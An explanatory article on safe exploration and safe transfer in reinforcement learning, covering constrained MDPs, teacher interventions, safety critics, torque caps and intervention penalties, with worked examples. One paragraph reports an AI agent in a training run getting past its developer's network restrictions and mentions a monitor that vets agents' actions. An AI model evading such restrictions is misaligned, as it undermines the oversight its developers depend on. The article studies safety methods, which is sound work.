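# Safe exploration and safe transfer with a teacher or a safety critic in reinforcement learning

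## Why is exploration dangerous, and what can a teacher or critic change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or a program) learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. The agent isn't told which action is right, so it has to experiment, and on a physical machine some experiments cause damage. Research on safe exploration studies how to limit that damage while still letting the agent learn by trial and error. In one family of methods, the protection comes from something separate from the part of the agent that pursues the task. This can be a teacher that takes over in dangerous moments, a learned critic that blocks risky actions, or a limit on the force a robot may apply.

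### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

Suppose a robot arm has to carry glasses from a rack to a shelf. Many times a second, its sensors measure the state, $s$, which consists of the angle and speed of each joint and the position of the glass. The arm responds with an action, $a$, here a torque (a turning force) for each motor, which leads to a new state. The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Each step also yields a reward, $r$, a number calculated with a formula that a designer wrote. The formula might give a small reward for every centimetre nearer the shelf and a larger one for setting a glass down. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the arm's action in each state. The arm learns by changing its policy to earn more reward.

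A firm grip at the start pays off only later, so the arm has to look beyond the next reward. The usual target is the return, the sum of all rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the arm can expect on average from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the arm first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The arm can therefore use the Q-function to compare actions before taking any of them. With failures in place of rewards, the Q-function estimates how dangerous an action is.

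These estimates begin as guesses, and only data can correct them, so the agent has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look best on present information but help the agent learn about its environment. Common exploration methods take no account of danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats unfamiliar actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. In a video game the worst outcome is a lower score, but a robot arm that applies a random torque can smash the glass, damage its own joints or hit someone nearby. Some mistakes also end the learning by leaving the robot broken or stuck. Amodei and colleagues point out that more sophisticated exploration can be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan over many steps may do more harm than one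 that acts at random.

They define safe exploration as the problem of letting an agent try things out without causing harm or getting into irreversible situations that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Their example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The definition allows small harms when what the agent learns justifies them. Engineers need a numerical limit on harm, which the definition doesn't give.

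### Safety as a constraint

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a place for that figure. A Markov decision process is the arrangement above (states, actions, dynamics and rewards), on the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ for harmful events and a budget $d$ for their expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

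$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many episodes under policy $\pi$. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this discounted form. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler cost, the number of visits to a set of unsafe states, and keeps its expected value at or below a limit $\kappa$. In that paper an unsafe state ends the episode, so an episode contains at most one failure and $\kappa$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. A limit of 0.01 allows, on average, one broken glass in a hundred attempts. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) limits expected damage. Its example is a self-driving car that should have fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles.

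Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping cost separate from reward, instead of combining them into one score, prevents an agent from reaching a high score through harmful behaviour. However, a policy that very rarely causes a terrible accident can stay within a budget for average cost unless the cost rises steeply with the severity of the harm. The more serious gap for a learning robot is that the formula constrains only the policy that solves the problem, not the policies the robot tries while learning.

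### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

Training produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$. A method achieves safety at convergence if the policy on which it finally settles respects the budget. Safety during learning is the stronger requirement that every policy in the sequence does so:

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 1, \dots, N$$

Here $J_c(\pi_n)$ is the expected total cost of the $n$-th policy. Wendl and colleagues call this the crux of safe exploration: a learner may perform its task badly for a while, but it must be safe in every episode.

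Suppose that the arm's drop rate falls steadily from 50 per cent to zero over its first 2,000 attempts and stays at zero afterwards. The final policy drops no glasses, but the arm drops about 500 while learning it. That may be acceptable for glasses, but not for collisions between the arm and a person, which no later improvement in the policy makes up for.

The most natural remedy is to deduct points for failure. Held and colleagues write such a penalty as

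$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda \max\big(0,\ u(s_t) - u'_{\lim}\big)^2$$

where $u(s)$ measures how close a state is to danger, for instance how far the glass tilts, $u'_{\lim}$ is a working limit and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The working limit starts out stricter than the true one. Over the course of training the method relaxes it towards the true limit and raises $\lambda$, so that the policy which finally emerges collects as much reward as it can without crossing the line. As Held and colleagues stress, penalty methods guarantee this only at convergence.

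The reason is that the penalty is zero until the glass has already tilted too far, so the arm learns of the mistake only by making it. A stricter working limit gives some warning, but a single violent movement can still go past both limits. The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose fast carrying earns 10 points on average and drops one glass in five, while slow carrying earns 8 and drops none. With a penalty of 5 per drop, fast carrying still averages 9 points, more than slow carrying. With a penalty of 50, it averages zero. But even with the larger penalty, the arm has to carry glasses fast to learn how often that drops them. Each update to the policy can also bring back violations that an earlier version avoided.

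Writing the problem as a CMDP does not by itself make training safe. Turchetta and colleagues note that several existing CMDP algorithms find a nearly optimal and nearly permissible policy, given enough experience, but break the constraints during training. They treat "eventual safety" and "learning safety" as separate propositions with their own conditions, and proving one does not prove the other.

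Unsafe exploration now concerns software agents as well as robots. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models, although it wrote in its report that "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour" (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Learned monitors now judge the steps of tool-using agents as well. The monitor in *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines each proposed action before it executes and lets it proceed, asks for clarification or stops it.

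### Where knowledge of danger comes from

An agent with no prior knowledge of danger can learn what failure is only by failing. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Learning to be Safe* that learning and safety seem to be at odds for this reason. To avoid failing where failure would do serious harm, the agent has to get this knowledge from elsewhere. A little knowledge is often enough. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

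An agent can get experience of failure in a source setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, a laboratory with nothing fragile in it, or an easier version of the task. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest using periods when a robot moves slowly or a human is present. They mention past data too, such as records of car accidents, which provide examples of failure without causing new ones.

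A designer can also hand-code this knowledge. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and climbs whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works well when few things can go wrong and the designers know them in advance. For an agent that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures is probably too long to write. Other methods rely on mathematical assumptions about the dynamics, in particular that similar actions have similar results. Turchetta and colleagues object that driving violates this assumption, because a slight change in the controls can turn a safe pass into a collision.

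The remaining source is a supervisor who watches the agent as it learns. The agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for a person to judge each one. This is a strong practical reason to automate the supervision, although somebody then has to build knowledge of danger into the automatic system.

Even methods with formal guarantees depend on such knowledge. Wendl and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays within its cost budget in every training episode with high probability, but they assume that a cautious policy that meets the constraint is available from the start, for example from a simulator or earlier data. They say that methods with guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that can handle such tasks typically fail to ensure safety during learning. They count the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues among the methods that scale, which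 vary in how well they preserve safety in practice.

Safe transfer means applying what an agent learned in a source setting to a target setting where failures have serious consequences, and keeping failures there within a set limit from the first episode. Held and colleagues observed in 2017 that research on transferring policies mostly aimed to reduce the amount of new experience a robot needs, and did not examine how a policy behaves when it first runs in a new place, before it adapts. That first run is dangerous because the new place can differ from the one the robot trained in. A robot trained in an isolated room has never encountered a person, and a simulator always differs somewhat from the world it imitates. Srinivasan and colleagues define the problem so that the states, actions and failure label stay the same in both settings, while the dynamics, reward and starting conditions may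 change. Such changes can also affect a learned safety check. Amodei and colleagues warn that it may fail silently when the real data differ enough from its training data.

### Stepping in, vetoing and limiting force

In the method of Turchetta and colleagues, a teacher briefly takes over when the student (the learning agent) enters a dangerous state and moves it to a safe one. Srinivasan and colleagues use a safety critic that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure, and the agent may not take actions whose estimated probability exceeds a set threshold. Held and colleagues use neither a teacher nor a critic. In their method, the oldest of the three, a robot starts in a new environment with a low cap on its motor torques, and the cap rises as the robot proves safe.

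| Form of help | What people must supply beforehand | What the method can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in (Turchetta and colleagues) | A fixed set of interventions and their trigger states (the states in which they fire); approximate, local knowledge of the dynamics to design them; a way to evaluate the student's progress | The student's reward function; a policy for the task; a complete model of the dynamics |
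| Vetoing actions (Srinivasan and colleagues) | A source setting where failures are tolerable; a label that marks each state as a failure or not; a risk threshold | A hand-written description of the states and actions that lead to failure |
| Limiting force (Held and colleagues) | A safety constraint on states; an assumption about how damage grows with torque; a limit on expected damage; a low starting cap | A starting policy that is already safe |

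A teacher makes sense where engineers already have a reliable rescue, such as the systems that prevent an aircraft from stalling, but no good way to perform the task itself. A critic suits cases in which failure is easy to recognise afterwards but hard to describe in advance. Engineers can easily record that the arm has dropped a glass, but would find it much harder to list every combination of grip, speed and angle that ends in a drop. A cap on force requires neither a rescue nor a record of past failures, but it helps only if gentler movements do less harm. That is plausible when the arm bumps into a shelf, but less so when it needs a certain force to keep hold of the glass.

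Expected damage depends on how often failures happen and how much harm each one does. A teacher or a critic makes failures less frequent. A cap on torque mainly reduces the harm, so a robot under a low cap can fail fairly often and still stay within its damage limit. In every case, a person has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. If the label for the glass-carrying arm registers only drops, a glass that reaches the shelf with a crack in it counts as a success, and neither the teacher nor the critic nor the cap on force is set up to prevent the next crack.

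## How does a teacher keep a student safe while it learns?

Turchetta and colleagues explain their method, Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR), with the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. The parents first fit training wheels, later run behind the bicycle ready to catch the child, and then rely on knee and elbow guards. They don't need to be good cyclists themselves. They move on to the next safeguard once the child copes well with the current one, because training wheels left on too long hold the child back. In CISR, a curriculum is a sequence of such safeguards.

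### What an intervention does

Engineers supply a fixed list of interventions, numbered by $i$, before training, and the teacher uses one at a time. Each intervention has a set of trigger states, $\mathcal{D}_i$, in which the teacher takes over, and a reset distribution, $\mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s)$, which gives the probability that the teacher moves the student from trigger state $s$ to each state $s'$ outside the trigger set.

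For the student, an intervention amounts to a change in the dynamics:

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } s \notin \mathcal{D}_i \\ \mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{D}_i \end{cases}$$

Outside the trigger states everything works as before. Inside them the student's action has no effect, and the step earns no reward. If that were all, rescues would cost the student nothing and it could come to rely on them, so the teacher also caps their number. The student's problem under intervention $i$ is a new CMDP:

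$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_i\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } \mathcal{D}] \le \kappa_i \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } \mathcal{D}_i] \le \tau_i$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of unsafe states, $\kappa_i$ limits failures per episode and $\tau_i$ limits rescues per episode. In the experiments, the student solves this problem by subtracting a penalty for violations from its reward. The penalty's weight grows while the student exceeds a limit. When the teacher switches to another intervention, the student continues learning from its current policy and value estimates.

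### Two conditions for safety

Turchetta and colleagues prove one proposition about safety during learning and another about safety after the teacher is gone. A small example illustrates both. A student must cross a frozen lake, a grid of three rows and four columns, from the left end of the top row to the right end. The bottom row is open water and counts as failure. The middle and bottom rows are trigger states, and the teacher's reset puts the student back on the square it just left. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.98 and slips one square down with probability 0.02.

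Safety during learning requires that every unsafe state is also a trigger state, and that no single action from outside the trigger set can lead to an unsafe state. The grid meets both conditions. From the top row, the student can at worst slip into the middle row, where the teacher chooses the next square. The student therefore never reaches the water, even if it moves at random. The proof holds for every policy the student might try.

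The guarantee fails if the trigger zone is too thin. Suppose a gust of wind can push the student two squares at once, with probability 0.001 per move. A crossing takes at least three moves, so on about 0.3 per cent of crossings the student falls in before the teacher can act. Adding the top row to the trigger states would prevent these falls, but the student can only reach the goal through the top row.

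Eventual safety has a numerical condition. If the original problem permits a failure probability of $\kappa$ per episode, any policy that respects the teacher's two limits is also safe without the teacher, provided that

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

In the grid, a student that always heads right slips on average $0.02/0.98$ times per square, so the teacher rescues it about 0.061 times per crossing. The student can't reach the water during training, so $\kappa_i$ can be zero. Suppose the designers accept failure in 7 per cent of crossings and set $\tau_i$ to 0.07. The student meets the teacher's limit, and the teacher leaves. The chance that the student then slips into the middle row at least once in a crossing is $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9 per cent. Nobody knows what it will do there, because the teacher has always acted for it in that row. But even if it always walks straight into the water,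 it fails in only 5.9 per cent of crossings, which is within the 7 per cent that the designers accept. If they accept only 5 per cent, the condition on the sum rules out leaving $\tau_i$ at 0.07, because the same student would still meet the teacher's limit and might then fail too often alone.

The general proof follows the same steps. An episode with the teacher is identical to one without until the first rescue, so the chance of needing a rescue is the same in both. That chance is at most the average number of rescues, $\tau_i$. In the worst case, every episode that needs a rescue ends in failure without the teacher. Episodes that need no rescue are identical with and without the teacher, and they add at most $\kappa_i$ to the chance of failure.

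Neither proposition guarantees that the student will find a policy within the limits. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the student's learning algorithm finds such a policy if one exists, and that training lasts long enough. If the student still exceeds the cap on rescues when training ends, the propositions don't guarantee its safety afterwards, even if it trained safely.

### How the teacher learns to teach

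Any sequence of interventions that meets the first condition keeps the student safe, but the order affects how well the student performs in the end. The teacher learns a good order by trying curricula on one student after another.

Before each possible switch, the teacher tests the student to measure its average return under the current intervention and how far its rate of rescues exceeds the tolerance. It moves to the next intervention when the return is above one threshold and the excess is below another. A curriculum with at most $K$ switches therefore has $3K+1$ parameters, made up of $K+1$ interventions and $2K$ thresholds.

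Each setting of these parameters requires at least one full training run, so the teacher can't test many. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to problems that allow few trials. A statistical model fitted to the final returns of earlier students predicts the return for untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. The algorithm, GP-UCB, then picks the setting with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted return plus a margin for uncertainty.

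The teacher can do all this without knowing the student's reward, the dynamics or how to perform the task, as long as it is given interventions that work. It can judge progress by its own measure, and it doesn't have to tell the student where the trigger states are. It may also have abilities that the student lacks, such as setting a fallen bicycle upright.

Testing a half-trained student can be dangerous, so the method includes a special intervention for tests. This keeps the student safe, but the results tend to underestimate how well the student would do alone. For the final evaluation after training, Turchetta and colleagues measured each student's return in the original environment without protection.

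### Frozen Lake: hard and soft resets

Their first test is a harder version of Frozen Lake, a standard simulated problem. The student crosses a 10-by-10 map crowded with dangerous squares. Each move goes in the chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and to each side 10 per cent of the time. The student earns 6 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 points for every other step. Only the constraint discourages it from entering the dangerous squares.

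The teacher has three interventions. Soft reset 1 triggers when the student is one square from danger, and soft reset 2 triggers when it is two squares away. Both return the student to where it was one step earlier, and both allow 0.1 rescues per episode. The hard reset also triggers one square from danger, but it sends the student back to the start and allows no rescues. The teacher tuned its curriculum on 30 students, 10 with random settings and 20 with settings chosen by GP-UCB. Turchetta and colleagues then trained ten new students under each form of teaching and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

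| Teaching in Frozen Lake | Success after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset 1 only | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset 2 only | 82.7% | 0 |
| Bandit curriculum | 57.4% | 0 |
| Hard reset only | 0.0% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |

Without a teacher, a student failed about once every 36 steps of its training. All the taught students trained without failing, as the proposition predicts, but those taught with the hard reset learned nothing useful, because it sent them back to the start so often that they never explored far enough to find the goal. The soft resets let students reach the goal, but those students got used to recovering from mistakes that are final in the real environment, and their progress levelled off. The tuned curriculum starts with a soft reset, so that the student discovers the goal, and then switches to the hard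 reset, which sends the student back to the start after a mistake.

The bandit curriculum, an earlier method, finds which option works best by trying them all. It repeats that search with each new student, which wastes training time. The gap between 57.4 and 96.0 per cent is the best evidence that experience with earlier students helps the teacher.

### Lunar Lander: safer training, but not a safer pilot

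In Lunar Lander, the student must land a spacecraft on a flat pad in the middle of rugged ground. The ground changes in every episode, and the craft senses its own coordinates, speed and tilt but not its height above the surface, so it can be sure of landing safely only on the pad. Above the pad, the teacher intervenes when the craft descends too fast or tilts too far. Elsewhere, it intervenes when the craft drops below a funnel-shaped boundary that rises on both sides of the pad. Each intervention leaves the craft motionless and upright in a safe position.

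The two interventions differ in the slope of the funnel. Horizontally, the map runs from −1 to 1 and the pad from −0.2 to 0.2. At position 0.6, the "Wide" intervention triggers below a height of 0.2, while the "Narrow" one triggers below a height of 8, which effectively confines the craft to the air above the pad. Students trained with Narrow learned fast but soon stopped improving because they never saw most of the environment, and they landed successfully in 72.4 per cent of tests. Students trained with Wide learned more slowly but succeeded in 81.4 per cent. The tuned curriculum starts with Narrow and then switches to Wide.

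Turchetta and colleagues also applied this curriculum, without retuning it, to two other kinds of student: those with noisy position sensors (a typical error of 2.5 per cent of the pad's width) and those with a smaller neural network (one hidden layer instead of two).

| Student | Teaching | Successful test landings | Failed test landings | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in tuning | Tuned curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
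| Same kind as in tuning | No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Noisy sensors | Tuned curriculum | 86.7% | 10.5% | 2.95 |
| Noisy sensors | No teacher | 85.5% | 11.8% | 1,651.9 |
| Smaller network | Tuned curriculum | 92.2% | 6.6% | 2.2 |
| Smaller network | No teacher | 92.4% | 6.1% | 1,368.1 |

For the standard student, the teacher reduced training failures by a factor of almost 770. The few remaining failures show that the interventions do not completely surround the unsafe states in this environment, so the proposition on learning safety does not strictly apply.

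Training with a teacher did not make the final policies safer. The taught student failed in 10.5 per cent of its test landings and the untaught one in 7.9 per cent. Their success rates, 88.4 and 90.1 per cent, are too close to mean much, and the order reversed when Turchetta and colleagues repeated the tuning with three random seeds (89.2 per cent for the taught students and 88.5 for the untaught, on average). With noisy sensors, the taught students look slightly safer in the table, but in the three-seed results they failed in about 13.5 per cent of landings, against 11.6 per cent for the untaught. A failure rate of about one in ten would be unacceptable for a real spacecraft, with or without a teacher.

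The results for the other two kinds of student are evidence of transfer only between learners, because the task, the physics and the interventions all stayed the same. In the test with noisy sensors, the teacher still received exact positions, as it might from a motion-capture system in a laboratory. Even so, the result is useful because a laboratory could tune a curriculum on one model of robot and use it for the next.

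### What the method takes for granted

CISR can be criticized for assuming that the teacher already has an intervention that prevents every failure, since building one is the hardest part of safe exploration. Turchetta and colleagues reply that such mechanisms exist, citing systems that keep aircraft from stalling or colliding. This reply is convincing for aircraft but less so for their own experiments, in which the simulator stops the spacecraft in mid-air and moves it. A real craft would need a controller that could do this in time and with the fuel left. Other researchers have trained the reset policy alongside the task policy, which removes the need to design it by hand but means that the reset policy also starts out untrained.

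They also assume that the interventions are unavailable after training, reasoning that a safeguard practical enough to keep would become part of the robot. Engineers who can keep the safeguard therefore need the cap on rescues less, while those who can't are left with the 10.5 per cent.

Another objection to CISR is that it has to train several additional agents before it can teach the intended student (Toonen and Simão, 2025, *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*). For Lunar Lander, the teacher tried 14 settings on classes of ten, so 140 students trained for 1.5 million steps each. If they failed about as often as students under Narrow or Wide alone (1.0 and 3.4 times each), they had between 140 and 480 training failures altogether, far fewer than a single student without a teacher. That estimate leaves out failures in the unprotected final tests, which the published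 counts do not include. On physical robots those tests would do real damage, and the only way to avoid it would be to grade students under the protective intervention or to tune the teacher in simulation. Turchetta and colleagues propose simulation, but both of their environments are simulated, so they did not test whether a teacher tuned on simulated students can teach a physical one.

In CISR the designer may label any states unsafe, so Toonen and Simão are not quite right when they also object that it treats only unrecoverable states as unsafe. That definition fits the earlier work on learned resets, whose notion of safety Turchetta and colleagues call "much more specialized than in CISR". Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, are more exact in saying that CISR addresses a less general problem than the usual CMDP. Failure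 is a yes-or-no event that ends the episode, so CISR as published cannot represent minor damage that an agent may cause a few times, such as wear on a gearbox.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) makes the related criticism that CISR's constraints are averages over episodes, whereas some applications need every episode to stay within its limit. This criticism applies to the trained policy. During training, however, no episode can fail if the trigger states fully surround the danger.

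### Adjusting a safety budget instead of intervening

Sootla and colleagues offer a way to make training safer without a teacher that has to practise on other students. They first add one number to the state, the safety budget that the agent has left. It starts at $z_0 = d$ and falls with every cost $l$ the agent incurs:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})}{\gamma_l}$$

Dividing by $\gamma_l$, the discount factor for costs, keeps the remaining budget consistent when later costs count for less. With $\gamma_l = 1$, each cost is simply subtracted from the budget. Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 and two routes to its goal, which cross halfway. One route has a cost of 8 before the crossing and 1 after it, and the other has a cost of 1 before and 8 after. Either route totals 9, which is within the budget, but a robot that takes the higher-cost half of each reaches 16. At the crossing,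 the robot needs the remaining budget to tell which first half it took, because its position is the same either way. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state, which they call safety state augmentation.

Their training method, Simmer, starts with a strict initial budget and relaxes it towards the target as training proceeds, because lower budgets had usually produced smaller bursts of cost. One version uses a PI controller, a standard device in control engineering that reacts to both the present error and the sum of past errors. It raises the budget when the agent's costs are below a planned value and reduces it when they are above. A second version learns by trial and error whether to lower, hold or raise the budget. On a simulated pendulum, both versions reduced the number of episodes that broke the constraint, apart from an initial burst.

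On six navigation tasks with simulated robots, Sootla and colleagues used a schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The average cost per step over all of training was 22 to 30 per cent lower than with the same algorithm at a constant budget of 25. Much of that reduction comes from the schedule itself, because its four budgets average 17.5, which is 30 per cent below 25. The agents did keep to the stricter limits, and they lost little reward on most of the tasks. The exception was a task in which a car drives to a goal, where the final return fell from 27.5 to 24.0. Training also took more experience, because the agent in effect had to learn a new policy for each budget.

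Sootla and colleagues prefer their own method, Simmer, when an agent has to learn a new task with little prior information, and CISR when a rule for choosing the constraints can carry over from another task. Simmer does not rescue the agent, so it cannot prevent the first violations, and they call the initial burst of violations "an inevitable reality" of their approach. They suggest adding reset policies like those in CISR. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether engineers have a working way to rescue the agent, which would let an untrained agent learn with few failures or none. A strict budget without a rescue can only reduce the number of early failures.

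### Curricula since CISR

Some later methods change the constraint in the opposite direction, from loose to tight. In the problem Tzannetos and colleagues study, an episode earns reward only if its total cost stays within a budget, so a beginner held to the final budget would almost never earn any reward to learn from. Their teacher therefore chooses the budget closest to the final one at which the current policy still earns a set minimum of reward. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that a curriculum over sets of constraints gives a higher return in deployment than training under the strict set alone. These methods suit cases where only the finished policy has to obey the limit, such as a robot trained in simulation, where crashes do no damage. On a physical robot, a loose start would allow the most dangerous behavior when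 the student is least competent.

Other methods leave the constraint alone and choose which tasks the student practises. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary curricula can make safety worse. In one of its mazes, the direct line from the easy goals to the difficult ones crosses a hazardous area. An existing curriculum method moved the practice goals along that line, so the student either drove through the hazards or learned to avoid them and never reached the difficult goals. The paper's own method first selects tasks with low cost, then tasks with high reward, and then moves towards the final tasks. In three simulated environments, its students ended with zero cost and the highest success rates. Among the methods that achieved this in a given environment, it also had the lowest total excess cost during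 training.

Koprulu and colleagues did not test their method against CISR. CISR needs control over what happens to the student in a dangerous state, while their method needs only control over the task setup, such as the position of the goal. However, their method gives no guarantee about violations, and if the initial tasks are unsafe, it may take several rounds to find safe ones. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) also generates practice scenarios in sequence, and aims to improve a probabilistic guarantee of safety.

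Toonen and Simão avoid training a teacher by designing seven navigation tasks by hand, each slightly harder than the one before. The agent advances after enough successful rounds at an acceptable cost. With one common algorithm, this reduced the excess cost on the three hardest tasks, mainly by lowering the spike at the start of training, but it also slightly reduced the return. With two of the four algorithms, many agents never qualified for the final task. An agent that stays on easy tasks has fewer chances to fail, so a low number of violations is weak evidence of safety unless the agent has reached the task it is being trained for.

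Whether a curriculum helps depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, compares direct training with curricula and with the transfer of safe policies between tasks. Neither curricula nor transfer improved on direct training when a simple robot had to drive to a goal. Curricula helped a walking robot on a marked path and a humanoid with a height limit, while transfer helped only the walking robot. On the walking robot's task, direct training had produced policies so cautious that they left much of their safety budget unused.

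Most of these methods learn or adjust the curriculum but rely on engineers to design the rescue. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) replaces the hand-built reset controller with a teacher policy learned on an earlier task. The teacher takes over from the student when a safety condition triggers it, and intervenes less as training goes on. The paper explicitly does not treat the teacher as a safety expert, so the student's protection depends on how well the behaviour learned on the earlier task suits the dangers of the new one.

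## Can the help be withdrawn once the agent has learned?

A teacher that intervenes less and less can eventually stop, provided the student has learned to avoid danger on its own. The student may not have learned this, because each rescue spares it the consequence it would have learned from. This happened to students trained with soft resets in Frozen Lake. Capping rescues, as CISR does, is one way to counter it.

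### How a free rescue makes danger pay

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. A corridor is safe and earns 8 points. A shortcut along the top of an open staircase earns 10, but the robot slips towards the edge on 30 per cent of trips. Without help, a slip ends in a fall and earns nothing, so the shortcut averages 7 points and the corridor is the better choice. Now a teacher catches the robot after every slip and sets it back on the path, and the robot arrives a little late and earns 9. The shortcut then averages

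$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 9 = 9.7$$

The robot learns to take the shortcut, and once the teacher leaves, it falls on 30 per cent of its trips.

A penalty of $f$ points per rescue lowers the shortcut's average to $9.7 - 0.3f$, which drops below the corridor's 8 points when $f$ exceeds about 5.7. With a penalty of 6, for example, the shortcut averages 7.9 points and the robot switches to the corridor. Rarer slips require a larger penalty. If the robot slips on only 3 per cent of trips, the shortcut averages 9.97 points before any penalty, and $f$ has to exceed about 66. Designers seldom know in advance how often the robot will slip, so they can easily set the penalty too low.

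### Charging for interventions

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose a method, SAILR, in which even a small charge can be enough. It needs a backup policy $\mu$ that is safe from the starting state, such as braking to a standstill, but the backup doesn't have to be any good at the task. It also needs an estimate, $\bar{Q}(s,a)$, of the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup acts from then on. The backup takes over when

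$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The left side, called an advantage, is the extra risk of taking the proposed action instead of letting the backup act at once. Suppose that braking now would fail with probability 0.02, and that taking one more step forward before braking would raise this to 0.10. The extra risk is 0.08, so the backup takes over if the threshold $\eta$ is 0.05. In a worse state, where the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.62, the agent keeps control because the backup would reduce the risk by only 0.02. A limit on total risk, like the one Srinivasan and colleagues set for their critic, would rule out both actions in that state.

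At each intervention, the algorithm records the agent's proposed action with a penalty and ends the episode in the training data, so the agent earns nothing after a rescue. In the staircase example, this cutoff alone would bring the shortcut back down to 7 points. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from these data, whereas CISR needs one that handles constraints.

The penalty can be small because the rule never blocks every action in a state. The action with the lowest estimated risk is no riskier than the backup's own choice, so its advantage is zero or less. The agent can therefore always avoid the penalty. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for the modified problem never triggers an intervention if the penalty is above zero. The delivery robot could not avoid the penalty after a slip, because the teacher rescued it whatever it did.

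In an example from Wagener and colleagues, an agent can get a reward of 1 by starting down a path that leads, $T$ steps later, to a state where every action triggers an intervention. Discounting multiplies the penalty for that intervention by $\gamma^T$, so the path is still worth taking unless the penalty exceeds $1/\gamma^T$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 500$, that is about 152, and such large penalties can make the agent's estimates of its return very noisy.

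Their main theorem concerns the trained policy $\hat{\pi}$ after the backup has gone. With a penalty of 1, its discounted probability of failure satisfies

$$\bar{V}^{\hat{\pi}} \le \bar{Q}(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the backup's estimated risk from the starting states $d_0$. The slack $\sigma$ allows for a risk estimate that is too optimistic, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent's return falls below the best possible return in the modified problem. An agent that learns well under a good rule is therefore almost as safe without help as the backup is.

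The division by $1-\gamma$ weakens this guarantee considerably. In one experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\eta$ was 0.08, so the bound is at least 8, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. A tighter inequality in the proof still allows a failure probability of 0.89. The theorem gives a useful guarantee only when $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are close to zero. The agent may also lose up to a tenth of the maximum return if the rule would interrupt the best policy in 5 per cent of episodes.

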